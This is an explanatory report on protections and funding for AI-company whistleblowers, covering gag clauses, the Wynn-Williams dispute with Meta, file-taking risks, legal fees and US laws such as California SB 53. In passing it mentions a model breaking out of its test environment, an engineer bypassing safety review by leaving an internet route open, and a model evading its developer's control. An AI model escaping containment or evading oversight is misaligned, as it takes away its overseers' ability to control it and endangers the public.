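Developers changed their published policies in response. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it recognises that staff may go to government agencies. In that month's version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause existed.

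This autumn Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had just left Google DeepMind, posted a clause from an agreement he signed in 2024 that he said "forbids any criticism forever", with no exemption for protected disclosures. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and on 3 November Google said it had removed the post-employment restriction for new hires. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that existing contracts are unchanged. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, but staff still want it removed from existing contracts. One told The Washington Post that if a clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*).

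### Wynn-Williams and Meta

A company's assurance that it will not enforce a clause protects an insider less than an amended contract does. Sarah Wynn-Williams's dispute with Meta is the best recent example, though it is not about AI safety.

Facebook, now Meta, dismissed Wynn-Williams as director of global public policy in 2017. She says this happened while she was gathering evidence for a sexual harassment investigation into her manager. Meta says it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that the investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded. In September 2017 she signed a severance agreement that required her to arbitrate disputes and barred her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company. Wynn-Williams (2026), in *Complaint*, says she signed under duress because her family's health cover and about $329,000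 in unpaid expenses depended on it. Meta's lawyers say she accepted arbitration along with a $780,000 payout, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

In 2018 Facebook said it would stop forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration, and in 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require staff to sign non-disparagement clauses barring them from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on both statements. She sent the SEC a 78-page report in April 2024 and filed a complaint with the Justice Department in March 2025, the month her memoir, *Careless People*, came out.

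Meta went to arbitration days before publication. On 12 March an emergency arbitrator found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order (Insurance Journal (2025)). The book had come out in the United States the day before, and he had no power to stop the publisher selling it. But he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it and to make no disparaging comments about Meta, whether or not she believed them to be true. Truth would have been a defence in a defamation case. She was absent from the hearing, and says Meta sent notice to a defunct email address.

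She asked the arbitrator to lift the order. On 31 March he refused, and suggested that she could not hold "informal discussions" with legislators in the United States or Europe, because the legislators might repeat the book's contents to the public. Nine days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee about Meta and China. Meta declined to tell a reporter whether it would seek sanctions over her testimony.

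Meta is seeking $50,000 from the *Careless People* author for each alleged violation, according to her lawsuit, which also accuses the company of sending people to photograph her at events (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). Meta replied that the book was full of false claims, that an arbitrator had already found it in breach of her agreement, and that she was using the courts to sell it. She says the arbitrator made no findings about the book's contents. Mediaite's *‘Hostage Situation’* describes how she sat through her own panel at this year's Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, without speaking or nodding, on her lawyer's advice. Meta responded that the arbitrator had issued the order and that the company was entitled to ask her to observe it.

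On 4 September a federal judge in California ruled that the former Facebook executive had challenged the order too late, because she had "thoroughly" taken part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing (Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The order still bound her when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November, and she had to avoid speaking directly about her years at Facebook, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*.

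The ruling turned on delay, so it does not settle whether a company may restrict testimony by contract. The order has kept her from talking about Meta in interviews and at festivals for over a year and a half, but it did not stop her from testifying in the Senate. An insider speaking to Congress is much safer legally at a formal hearing, preferably under subpoena, than in an informal conversation with a senator's aide. The arbitrator's remark about legislators interprets one agreement and binds nobody else, but an aide who wants to help a witness can get the committee to formally request her evidence.

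She might have been better protected under a newer agreement. Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, employers cannot enforce exit terms that would stop an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. An AI engineer who leaves a California company today has that protection, but again only if she reasonably believes the conduct was unlawful.

### The case for strict secrecy

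Companies have good reasons for keeping staff quiet about their technology. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The case has not come to trial. Some of the insiders who raised alarms at OpenAI wanted more secrecy. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, for years before the arrest, employees had complained that controls were too lax and that foreign governments could get at the company's technology with relative ease.

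Confidentiality agreements also help protect companies from competitors. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public, and a company may not have that protection at all unless it takes reasonable steps, such as using these agreements, to keep the information secret. A security team that sees someone download a thousand files can't tell whether they are for a regulator or a competitor. OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers this autumn for mishandling sensitive information, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The three deny sharing anything confidential.

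All of this supports strict rules about code, designs and security weaknesses, but it gives much less support to a lifetime ban on criticism. Such a ban protects no technology, and it would stop a former employee from calling a company careless even if the criticism were based on the company's own press releases.

### Remembering, describing and taking files

An insider can give investigators what she remembers, a description of the company's records, or the records themselves. Trade secret law can apply to what she remembers, but sharing it involves no copying, and a court can order her to do so. Describing records is often the most useful thing she can do. If she tells a state attorney general that a log from a certain week is in the evaluation team's folder, the state can subpoena it and the company has to produce it. This way, she takes nothing, and there is no dispute about where the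 log came from.

Taking files is riskier because the trade secret immunity covers disclosing a secret and expressly does not excuse unlawful access to it. The U.S. Code's provisions on *Economic espionage* and trade secret theft make unauthorised copying, photographing and downloading a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A prosecutor must show that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner and knew this would harm the owner. An employee who copies one log for a regulator has no such intention. Her employer can still dismiss or sue her for the copying, and departing staff often have to certify that they have returned everything.

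Courts have ruled both for and against insiders who copied their employers' files. Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a subsidiary of the defence company General Dynamics, copied almost eleven gigabytes of files before suing it for fraud on the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's claim against her for breach of contract. The judges saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but said it could not cover such vast and indiscriminate copying. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, copied records he had come across in his work, gave some to regulators and emailed some to his mother for safekeeping. The bank sued him, and in 2017 a federal judge let him argue that public policy protected what he had done. A jury later awarded him $1.5 million in his own suit against the bank.

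New Jersey's highest court has set out the most detailed test for when employees may copy their employer's documents. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), it restored a jury's verdict for a personnel manager who had copied some 1,800 pages for her discrimination case. It told judges to weigh, among other things, how the employee got the documents, whom she showed them to, whether she broke a clear company policy, and why she copied them instead of just describing them. Five years later, the same court allowed the prosecution of a school board clerk who had taken documents for a similar lawsuit, though she could still argue in her defense that she had an honest claim to them.

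The employees who did well had usually come across the documents in their ordinary work, taken those relevant to the complaint, and shown them to a lawyer or a regulator. Searching colleagues' folders for evidence is much harder to defend. It is best to avoid documents containing legal advice to the company, because a court may disqualify a lawyer who reads the other side's privileged papers. An insider who has already copied something should ask a lawyer before deleting or returning it, because deleting it after an incident may be obstruction.

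### Weights, designs and classified work

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's monitoring. An insider would rarely, if ever, need to hand over the weights to prove an incident, because the evidence of what a model did is in logs and test reports. A judge applying any of the tests above would almost certainly find taking them disproportionate. Giving them to a foreign government, even to a friendly regulator, would be worse, since stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to fifteen years in prison. If the danger is that the weights are poorly guarded, describing the weakness is enough.

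A model's architecture (its internal design) and training methods are easier to give away by accident, because a single sentence at a hearing can reveal them. A witness can usually explain that a model broke out of its test environment, and who knew, without explaining how the company built it. Her lawyer can agree on the limits of her testimony with the committee or court beforehand, and put anything technical into a sealed or confidential submission.

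Classified information is different because the secret belongs to the government and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime whatever the motive. AI company staff increasingly handle such information. Google, for example, has a classified contract with the Pentagon. Neither the trade secret immunity nor Rule 21F-17 protects an insider who discloses classified information. Even telling her own lawyer may be an offence if the lawyer is not authorised to hear it.

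She therefore needs cleared counsel, a lawyer who has the right security clearance and whom the agency has approved to receive the information in this matter. Few lawyers have a clearance, and the agency that grants the approval may be the one she is complaining about. While she waits, she can tell an ordinary lawyer the unclassified parts, such as her job, the dates and how her employer has treated her. That lawyer can find out which official may lawfully hear the rest. For contractors to the intelligence agencies, this is usually an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, who can pass an urgent concern to the intelligence committees of Congress.

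## Who pays for independent legal advice?

A first conversation with a lawyer can be free, but most later work is not. AIWI puts legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000, and even a witness who has no legal claim may need several days of a lawyer's time. Public money covers some witnesses. A British public inquiry can fund a witness's lawyer, and governments often provide lawyers for their own officials. An engineer at a private American AI developer usually has to rely on her employer, a charity, or a lawyer who agrees to be paid later.

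### The employer

Companies often pay for employees' lawyers after an incident, because a badly prepared witness can hurt the company too. Paying the legal bills as they arrive is called advancement, and reimbursing employees afterwards is called indemnification.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so section 145 of Delaware's corporation law applies to them. Under the Delaware Code, a company must pay legal costs only when a director or officer has successfully defended a case. It may choose to pay for other staff. Since 2021, "officer" has meant a short list of people for this purpose, such as the chief executive and the heads of finance and law. Someone can also join the list by agreeing in writing to count as an officer, as the blog California Corporate & Securities Law explains. A "head of safety" who never signed such an agreement probably has no more right to payment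 than a junior engineer.

Section 145 also deals with people who are parties to a case or are threatened with becoming one. A subpoena alone does not put a witness in either group, so the statute gives her no right to have the company pay for her lawyer. The company can still choose to pay, and many do.

For those it does cover, the company must find that the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. This could be a problem for the engineer who left the route to the internet open, because a company arguing that she bypassed its safety review has a reason to decide against her.

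An officer who wants advancement must first sign an undertaking, a promise to repay the money if she does not qualify for indemnification. For ordinary staff, the company can set its own terms, including the same promise. An engineer could therefore finish the case owing her employer all the legal fees it advanced. Before signing, she should find out what would trigger repayment and ask that a court, rather than the company, decide whether she has to repay.

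Many companies promise more in their bylaws or in individual contracts. Faegre Drinker's *What To Do When Your Company Receives a Demand for Indemnification* (2022) tells companies to check for such promises first, and an insider should do the same. Delaware law stops a company from repealing a bylaw after the event that gave rise to the claim, unless the bylaw already allowed this, so the version in force when she approved the test is the one that matters. Listed companies publish their bylaws, but staff of a private company may have to ask for them.

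California gives ordinary employees much more. Under section 2802 of the California Labor Code, an employer must cover all "necessary expenditures or losses" that an employee incurs as a direct consequence of doing her job or following instructions. This applies even if the instructions were unlawful, unless she believed they were unlawful when she obeyed them. An employee cannot sign this right away, and if she has to sue to enforce it, she can also recover her legal fees. If the hacked company sued our engineer personally, her employer would probably have to pay for her defence.

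The right to reimbursement covers only "necessary" legal costs. In 2013 a California appeal court ruled against a radio station employee who had turned down the lawyer offered by the station's insurer and hired his own. An insider who wants her employer to pay for independent counsel therefore needs a good reason to refuse the lawyer on offer, for example that the same lawyer also represents the manager who contradicts her.

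Section 2802 is also of little help when the employer sues. In *Nicholas Laboratories v. Chen*, summarised by the law firm Littler, a company sued its former employee and a court refused to make it pay for his successful defence. Duties to indemnify generally concern claims by outsiders. An insider whose employer sues her for breach of confidentiality should assume she will have to find the money elsewhere.

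The conduct rules stop the company from interfering with a lawyer it pays for, but not from ending the payments. A witness who knows this may soften her evidence without anyone asking her to. Her lawyer can reduce this pressure by getting the company to promise in writing, before the first interview, that payment does not depend on what she says and will continue if she leaves or loses her job.

### How prosecutors made KPMG stop paying

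Governments have also put pressure on companies over paying employees' legal fees. In early 2004 federal prosecutors were investigating the accounting firm KPMG over fraudulent tax shelters. On 18 February its chief executive told partners that the firm would pay for a competent lawyer for anyone the investigators wanted to question. A week later KPMG's lawyers met the prosecutors, hoping to save the firm from indictment, and the prosecutors asked about its plans for legal fees. Justice Department policy at the time allowed prosecutors to count it against a company if it paid for "culpable" employees' lawyers. According to one lawyer's notes, a prosecutor said the government would look at any voluntary payments "under a microscope".

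In March KPMG capped the legal fees it would cover at $400,000 per person, made payment conditional on cooperation with the government, and said it would stop paying for anyone who was indicted. It told one former partner's lawyer that it would pay if the partner cooperated and did not invoke her right against self-incrimination.

Thirteen former partners and employees challenged this, and the trial judge found that KPMG would have paid without regard to cost if the government had left it alone. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), the Second Circuit agreed that the policy was a direct consequence of the government's "overwhelming influence". It therefore treated KPMG's conduct as the government's own and held that this conduct violated the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees defendants a lawyer in criminal prosecutions. The court upheld the dismissal of the charges against all thirteen.

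On the day of the ruling, the Justice Department (2008) announced a new policy. Crowell & Moring told clients that under it, prosecutors could no longer consider whether a company was advancing its employees' legal fees when judging the company's cooperation.

*Stein* protects insiders from the government, not from their employers, so a developer that caps legal fees on its own initiative violates no constitutional right. The Sixth Amendment also doesn't cover a witness who isn't being prosecuted, so an engineer called before a Senate committee could not rely on it if her employer stopped paying her lawyer.

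### Three charities

An insider who doesn't want the company's money can apply for a grant from any of the three organisations on AIWI's list, though the grants differ a good deal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) runs a fund for AI safety whistleblowers. Psst.org helps tech workers and can match people who have reported similar concerns. The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in many industries since 2017. All three will advise people who have not yet spoken out, and the first consultation can be anonymous.

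| | LASST fund | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | AI insiders, including contractors, and supporters such as family and journalists | Current and former tech workers | Anyone who has disclosed wrongdoing or is doing so, in any sector |
| Proof of need | Not for whistleblowers | Case by case | Case by case; assets may count |
| Where | US legal issues | Worldwide | Worldwide |
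| Legal costs | Lawyers, courts, experts, subpoenas | Its own lawyers free; limited money for others | Lawyers and courts |
| Living costs | No | Yes, during proceedings | Yes, but not long-term |
| When it pays | Preferably after the cost arises | Can pay beforehand | Preferably beforehand |

The LASST fund appears to be the best fit for a witness, because AIWI's *LASST* lists "subpoenas or other discovery processes" among the costs it covers, whatever their source. But the fund exists for good-faith whistleblowing, so someone who received a subpoena without ever reporting anything would have to ask whether she qualifies. The same problem arises with The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund*, which defines a whistleblower as someone who has disclosed, or is disclosing, information about wrongdoing.

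It is also unclear whether the LASST fund is still open. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it as inactive and gives no reason. AIWI's comparison of the three funds lists it as taking requests, but that comparison dates from November 2025. LASST itself is still operating, since it helped to file a major lawsuit in November 2026, but this doesn't prove that it still has grants to give. Insiders should check that funding is available before relying on it.

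The Signals Network, Psst and AIWI are all small. The Signals Network (2025) received 151 requests in 2024, supported 40 people, and gave money directly to 13 of them, about one for every twelve requests. Slides by its director, Halgand-Mishra (2025), list an annual budget of $1 million and 443 requests already received in 2025. Psst had five employees at the time of Semafor's article *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, and AIWI calls its defence fund "small". A free consultation is therefore much easier to get than a grant.

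Grants can also come too late for a witness under subpoena. According to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, an application takes one or two days. But according to The Signals Network's own page, processing takes time and involves an initial assessment, sign-off by the executive director and a decision by a three-person committee. A witness due to testify next week therefore can't count on getting a grant in time. AIWI also considers The Signals Network a poor fit for national security cases and individual labour disputes, so a dismissed safety researcher has reason to explain the public danger before the dismissal.

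Insiders should use a personal device to contact any of them, because their employer may monitor work accounts. They should leave documents and confidential details out of the first message.

### When the payer is suing the industry

LASST takes sides in public disputes about AI. It says it campaigned against OpenAI's corporate restructuring and helped write a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, is also one of the lawyers in a suit that four advocacy groups filed on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, p. 1). The complaint opens with the Hugging Face breach. The groups want a court to block the companies from developing more advanced models (CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

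A witness who takes LASST's money should expect to be asked about it, because lawyers may question any witness about who pays her legal fees to show possible bias. A developer's lawyer would then point out that LASST's founder is trying to stop the developer's work. The funding doesn't make her evidence less true, and it matters little if logs support her account, but it could do real damage if the case depends on her word against her manager's.

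Company money can raise the same suspicion from the other side. An engineer who tells senators that the test was properly run looks no more neutral if the developer is paying her lawyer. Psst has a milder version of the problem, because its seed money came partly from individual donors whom it declined to name to the Columbia Journalism Review. A witness is in a worse position if she can't say who funded her lawyer.

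She would probably be safest taking a grant from LASST for an outside lawyer, rather than having LASST's own lawyers represent her. She would then have a lawyer with no part in the November suit. LASST's lawyers would also have to keep her confidences, but information that helps her could help their other clients too, and they would need to deal with that conflict. She should also disclose the funding herself before anyone asks. Paying her living costs requires more care than paying her legal fees, since American conduct rules bar lawyers from giving witnesses improper inducements and generally allow only reasonable expenses and compensation for lost time. A payment from a lawyer in the case in which she testifies would attract the most scrutiny.

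### Lawyers who wait for the money

A contingency lawyer charges nothing at first and takes a share of whatever the client wins. In American employment cases the share is commonly between a third and 40%. Some statutes also provide for fee-shifting, which makes an employer who loses pay the employee's lawyer. California's law protecting AI whistleblowers allows a court to award these fees. Both arrangements keep the lawyer independent of the company, but they give the lawyer a stake in the result, and a client may feel pushed to accept an early settlement.

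Whistleblower rewards work in a similar way, giving the person who reported an offence part of the fine or the money the government recovers. The share is 10–30% of sanctions under the SEC and tax programmes, and 15–30% of the money recovered under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the government (National Law Review's *Protecting Whistleblowers Takes More Than Keeping a Name Out of a Story* (2026)). Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who exposed tax evasion at UBS, received $104 million, but AIWI puts the average award under the False Claims Act at about $140,000. That act might cover a developer that lied to the Pentagon about its tests, but it would not cover one that was merely careless.

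A New York City bill sponsored by Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines recovered. It was one of several AI proposals before the council when former Anthropic and Google DeepMind researchers were due to testify there on 5 October (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). The Justice Department's new fraud division also ordered new whistleblower programmes on 1 October, according to Townhall's opinion column *Let Whistleblowers Whistle* (2026).

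Rewards are a poor way to pay a lawyer's bill, because the money comes only if the government wins, often years later. They also make the witness easier to discredit, since she profits if her account prevails. And they seldom help someone who waits for investigators to come to her. The SEC, for example, pays only for information given voluntarily, which generally means before it or another investigating authority has asked that person about the matter.

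Insurance and unions sometimes pay for a lawyer, but they are not much use to a witness who has no dispute with her employer. Section 145 lets a company insure any employee, but these policies mainly protect directors and officers from claims against them. British and German households often have legal expenses cover, which may pay for a dispute over a dismissal if they bought it before the trouble began. British unions commonly provide lawyers for members in employment disputes, usually only if they joined beforehand. Google DeepMind staff in London are trying to unionise, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*.

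### Two budgets

Suppose a test operator saw the alarms during the breach, made no decisions and has now been subpoenaed. Her lawyer spends six hours reading the logs and messages, eight preparing her, and six at the interview. At an assumed rate of $800 an hour, the preparation day costs $6,400 and the whole job $16,000. If she testifies in federal court, she gets a witness fee of $40 a day and her travel costs.

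Suppose a safety researcher earning $300,000 a year loses his job after reporting a danger and sues for two years. Legal fees at the top of AIWI's range come to $200,000. If he is out of work for six months, he loses another $150,000 in salary. AIWI reports that whistleblowers' income falls by an average of 7–10% a year. A 10% cut over the remaining eighteen months costs him $45,000. The total is $395,000 before any lost equity, which could easily be the largest item.

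The researcher has the far bigger legal bill, but he also has a claim that could pay it. If he settles for $800,000 and his contingency lawyer takes 40%, the lawyer earns $320,000 and he keeps $480,000. For work worth $200,000, the lawyer would want better than a 60% chance of winning. A lawyer will therefore take a strong case but may turn down a doubtful one. The operator has no claim, so no lawyer would represent him on contingency.

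| Possible payer | Operator with a subpoena | Dismissed researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Often, by choice; in California perhaps by law | No, it is the opponent |
| Contingency lawyer | No, there is nothing to win | Yes, if the case is strong |
| Fee-shifting | No | Only if he wins |
| Government reward | Unlikely once investigators have asked her | Possible, but years later |
| LASST fund, if open | Lists subpoenas, but she may not count as a whistleblower | Legal costs only |
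| Psst.org or The Signals Network | Free advice; a grant is doubtful | Legal and some living costs |

This leaves the operator dependent on her employer, which has the greatest interest in what she says. But $16,000 is trivial to a large developer, and as soon as the subpoena arrives she should ask the company in writing to pay that amount for a lawyer she chooses. If it refuses, she can get a free consultation and then hire a lawyer for the preparation day alone, for $6,400. She would go to the interview without a lawyer, which is a reasonable risk for someone who made no decisions.

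## Which laws protect AI company staff in the United States?

American employers can usually dismiss someone for any reason or none, so a fired insider can win a case only if a specific law forbade the dismissal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Staff of private companies have to rely on state laws and scattered federal laws that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes.

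Suppose a tester at an AI developer in San Francisco discovers that her team is running a powerful unreleased model while the software that flags the model's dangerous actions is broken. She tells her manager, who answers that the tests can't wait. She then writes to the state attorney general, and seven weeks later the company dismisses her. No regulation specifically requires developers to monitor their internal tests, but one of the laws below might still protect her. The deadline under each law runs from the retaliation.

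| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Deadline | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, a federal authority, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | None stated | Court orders and legal fees; the act doesn't mention damages |
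| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | One year to the Labor Commissioner; generally three to a court | Job, lost pay, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Two years | Job, lost pay, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
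| Illinois Whistleblower Act | All employees | Much the same as in New York | Government agencies, supervisors, company officers | None stated | Job, lost pay, legal fees, limited extra sums |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Staff of listed companies and some of their contractors | Fraud; breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | 180 days | Job, lost pay, legal fees, other damages |
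| Dodd-Frank | Anyone who has reported to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | The SEC, in writing | Generally six years | Job, double lost pay, legal fees |
| Federal contractor law | Staff of federal contractors and grantees | Substantial and specific dangers; breaches of law tied to a contract | Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement, company investigators | Three years | Job, lost pay, legal fees, other damages |

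### California

California matters most, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. *California § 1102.5*, the state's general whistleblower law, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of a statute or regulation. This applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, which matters to safety staff, who are hired to find problems. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court decided that a report counts even if the recipient already knew of the violation. The company therefore couldn't defeat the tester's claim by showing that her manager knew the monitoring was down.

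This law doesn't protect staff who report a danger that breaks no rule. But California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so they in effect write some of their own rules. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, for which the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

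If the tester's company has promised in its framework to monitor internal models, running the tests without working monitoring may be illegal. An employee in any role can report that under the general law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this expansion of what staff can report as the act's major success. The tester should read the framework before she writes to anyone, and quote the sentence she thinks the company is breaking. She should also check which version applied on the day of the test, since companies may change their frameworks if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

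An employee who reports her company doesn't have to be right, but she does need reasonable cause for her belief. A vague company framework makes that harder to show. If the company promised only suitable oversight, it can argue that having someone read the logs the next morning was suitable.

SB 53 also protects some reports about dangers that break no law, under a much narrower test. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways:

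- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The tester has to connect the broken monitoring software to a catastrophe. Reporting only that the monitoring is down would probably fail, but adding that the model can break into hospital networks unaided would give her a better chance. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, and that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might too. None of the incidents that leading developers recently disclosed has come near the act's thresholds, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The tester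 only has to show a risk, not actual harm, but without any precedent a company can more easily call her fears far-fetched.

Only "covered employees" can report such dangers, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. An early draft would have protected both employees and contractors, according to the institute's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The final text leaves out contractors and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, many job roles. A company must tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices in the workplace or in a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges. If the tester has acknowledged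 a yearly notice, she has some evidence that the company thought the act covered her.

She also has to choose the right recipient. The act names "the Attorney General" and "a federal authority". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that it's unclear whether the first means the state or federal attorney general, and whether the second includes a member of Congress. A disclosure to a journalist has no explicit protection, even when the danger is imminent.

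Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and share reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so a proper report can leave her unprotected. The act does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify the reporter, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. Staying anonymous also makes it harder to sue for retaliation, because the employee has to show that the company knew or suspected that she had reported.

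SB 53's best remedy is quick help from a court. A judge can issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues and keep it in force during an appeal, and must consider whether the retaliation will frighten other staff. The act is weaker on compensation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, criticises it for not explicitly allowing compensation for lost earnings or distress. Someone who reported a breach of the framework can claim lost pay under the general law instead. Someone who reported only a danger could try an older kind of claim, for dismissal that violates public policy, but would have to persuade a court that SB 53 expresses such a policy and sue within two years.

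California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation is unlikely to deter anyone. For a company earning $500 million a year, it amounts to 0.002% of revenue.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

In New York, the tester wouldn't need to find that her employer had broken a promise. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. She may tell public bodies including Congress, city councils and their members' staff, so New York protects some informal conversations that SB 53 may not.

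Before going outside the company, the tester must generally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The law waives this requirement in some cases, for example if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or that her supervisor already knows and won't act. She told her manager first and he refused to stop, so she would probably meet the requirement. From January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will also place specific duties on developers, and staff will be able to report breaches of them.

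Illinois, like New York, protects more than reports of legal violations, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states. Under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks for AI developers in New York and Illinois. Each duty that such frameworks impose makes it easier for staff to point to a violation.

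Connecticut's ordinary whistleblower law covers violations but not lawful dangers, and gives an employee only 90 days to sue. An unusual second statute bars private employers from punishing staff for speech that the federal or state constitution would protect against the government. In 2015 the state's highest court held, in a case against a property-investment arm of the bank UBS, that the statute can cover what employees say internally as part of their jobs, if it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. The tester's warning fits that description well. The company could reply that her speech substantially interfered with her work, and a judge can make an employee who sues without substantial justification pay the company's legal fees.

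Employees generally rely on the law of the state where they work, so these differences matter even within a single company. If two testers on the same team sent the same email, one working in San Francisco and the other in New York, the New Yorker might be the only one with a claim.

### Investors and government contracts

Federal law helps the tester mainly if she can connect the broken monitoring to something Congress already regulates, such as what companies tell investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules.

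Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Employees can now report some safety problems as possible deception of shareholders, though the listing doesn't make danger itself reportable. For example, if a listed developer has told investors that it monitors its internal models, an employee can report that it doesn't. Her report should say that investors may have been misled, because one that mentions only safety may not qualify. If the company retaliates, she must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, a deadline that is easy to miss while negotiating severance.

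Staff at a private developer usually can't use section 806. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended its protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors, but the case concerned firms that managed money for shareholders. An engineer whose employer sells AI services to a listed bank would have a much weaker argument for protection.

Dodd-Frank, the financial reform law of 2010, also protects staff of private companies and entitles them to double their lost pay if they win a retaliation claim. But in 2018 the Supreme Court limited its protection against retaliation to people who had reported to the SEC. The tester wrote only to her state's attorney general, so she wouldn't qualify. Courts have also let employers send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration, while a contract signed before the dispute can't force a Sarbanes-Oxley claim into arbitration.

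The tester may get more help from a law that protects employees who report wrongdoing by companies that hold federal contracts. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites this law as a model for AI legislation. Employees can also report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so if the tester's company sells its models to federal agencies, she may already have federal protection for a warning about lawful conduct. The statute doesn't plainly require the danger to arise from the contract, though any company would argue that it must, and it doesn't cover work for the intelligence agencies.

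### Proving that the report was the reason

The tester has to show that she made a protected report, that the company knew or suspected it, and that the company then harmed her because of it. The cause is usually the hardest part to prove, since few employers admit to retaliation.

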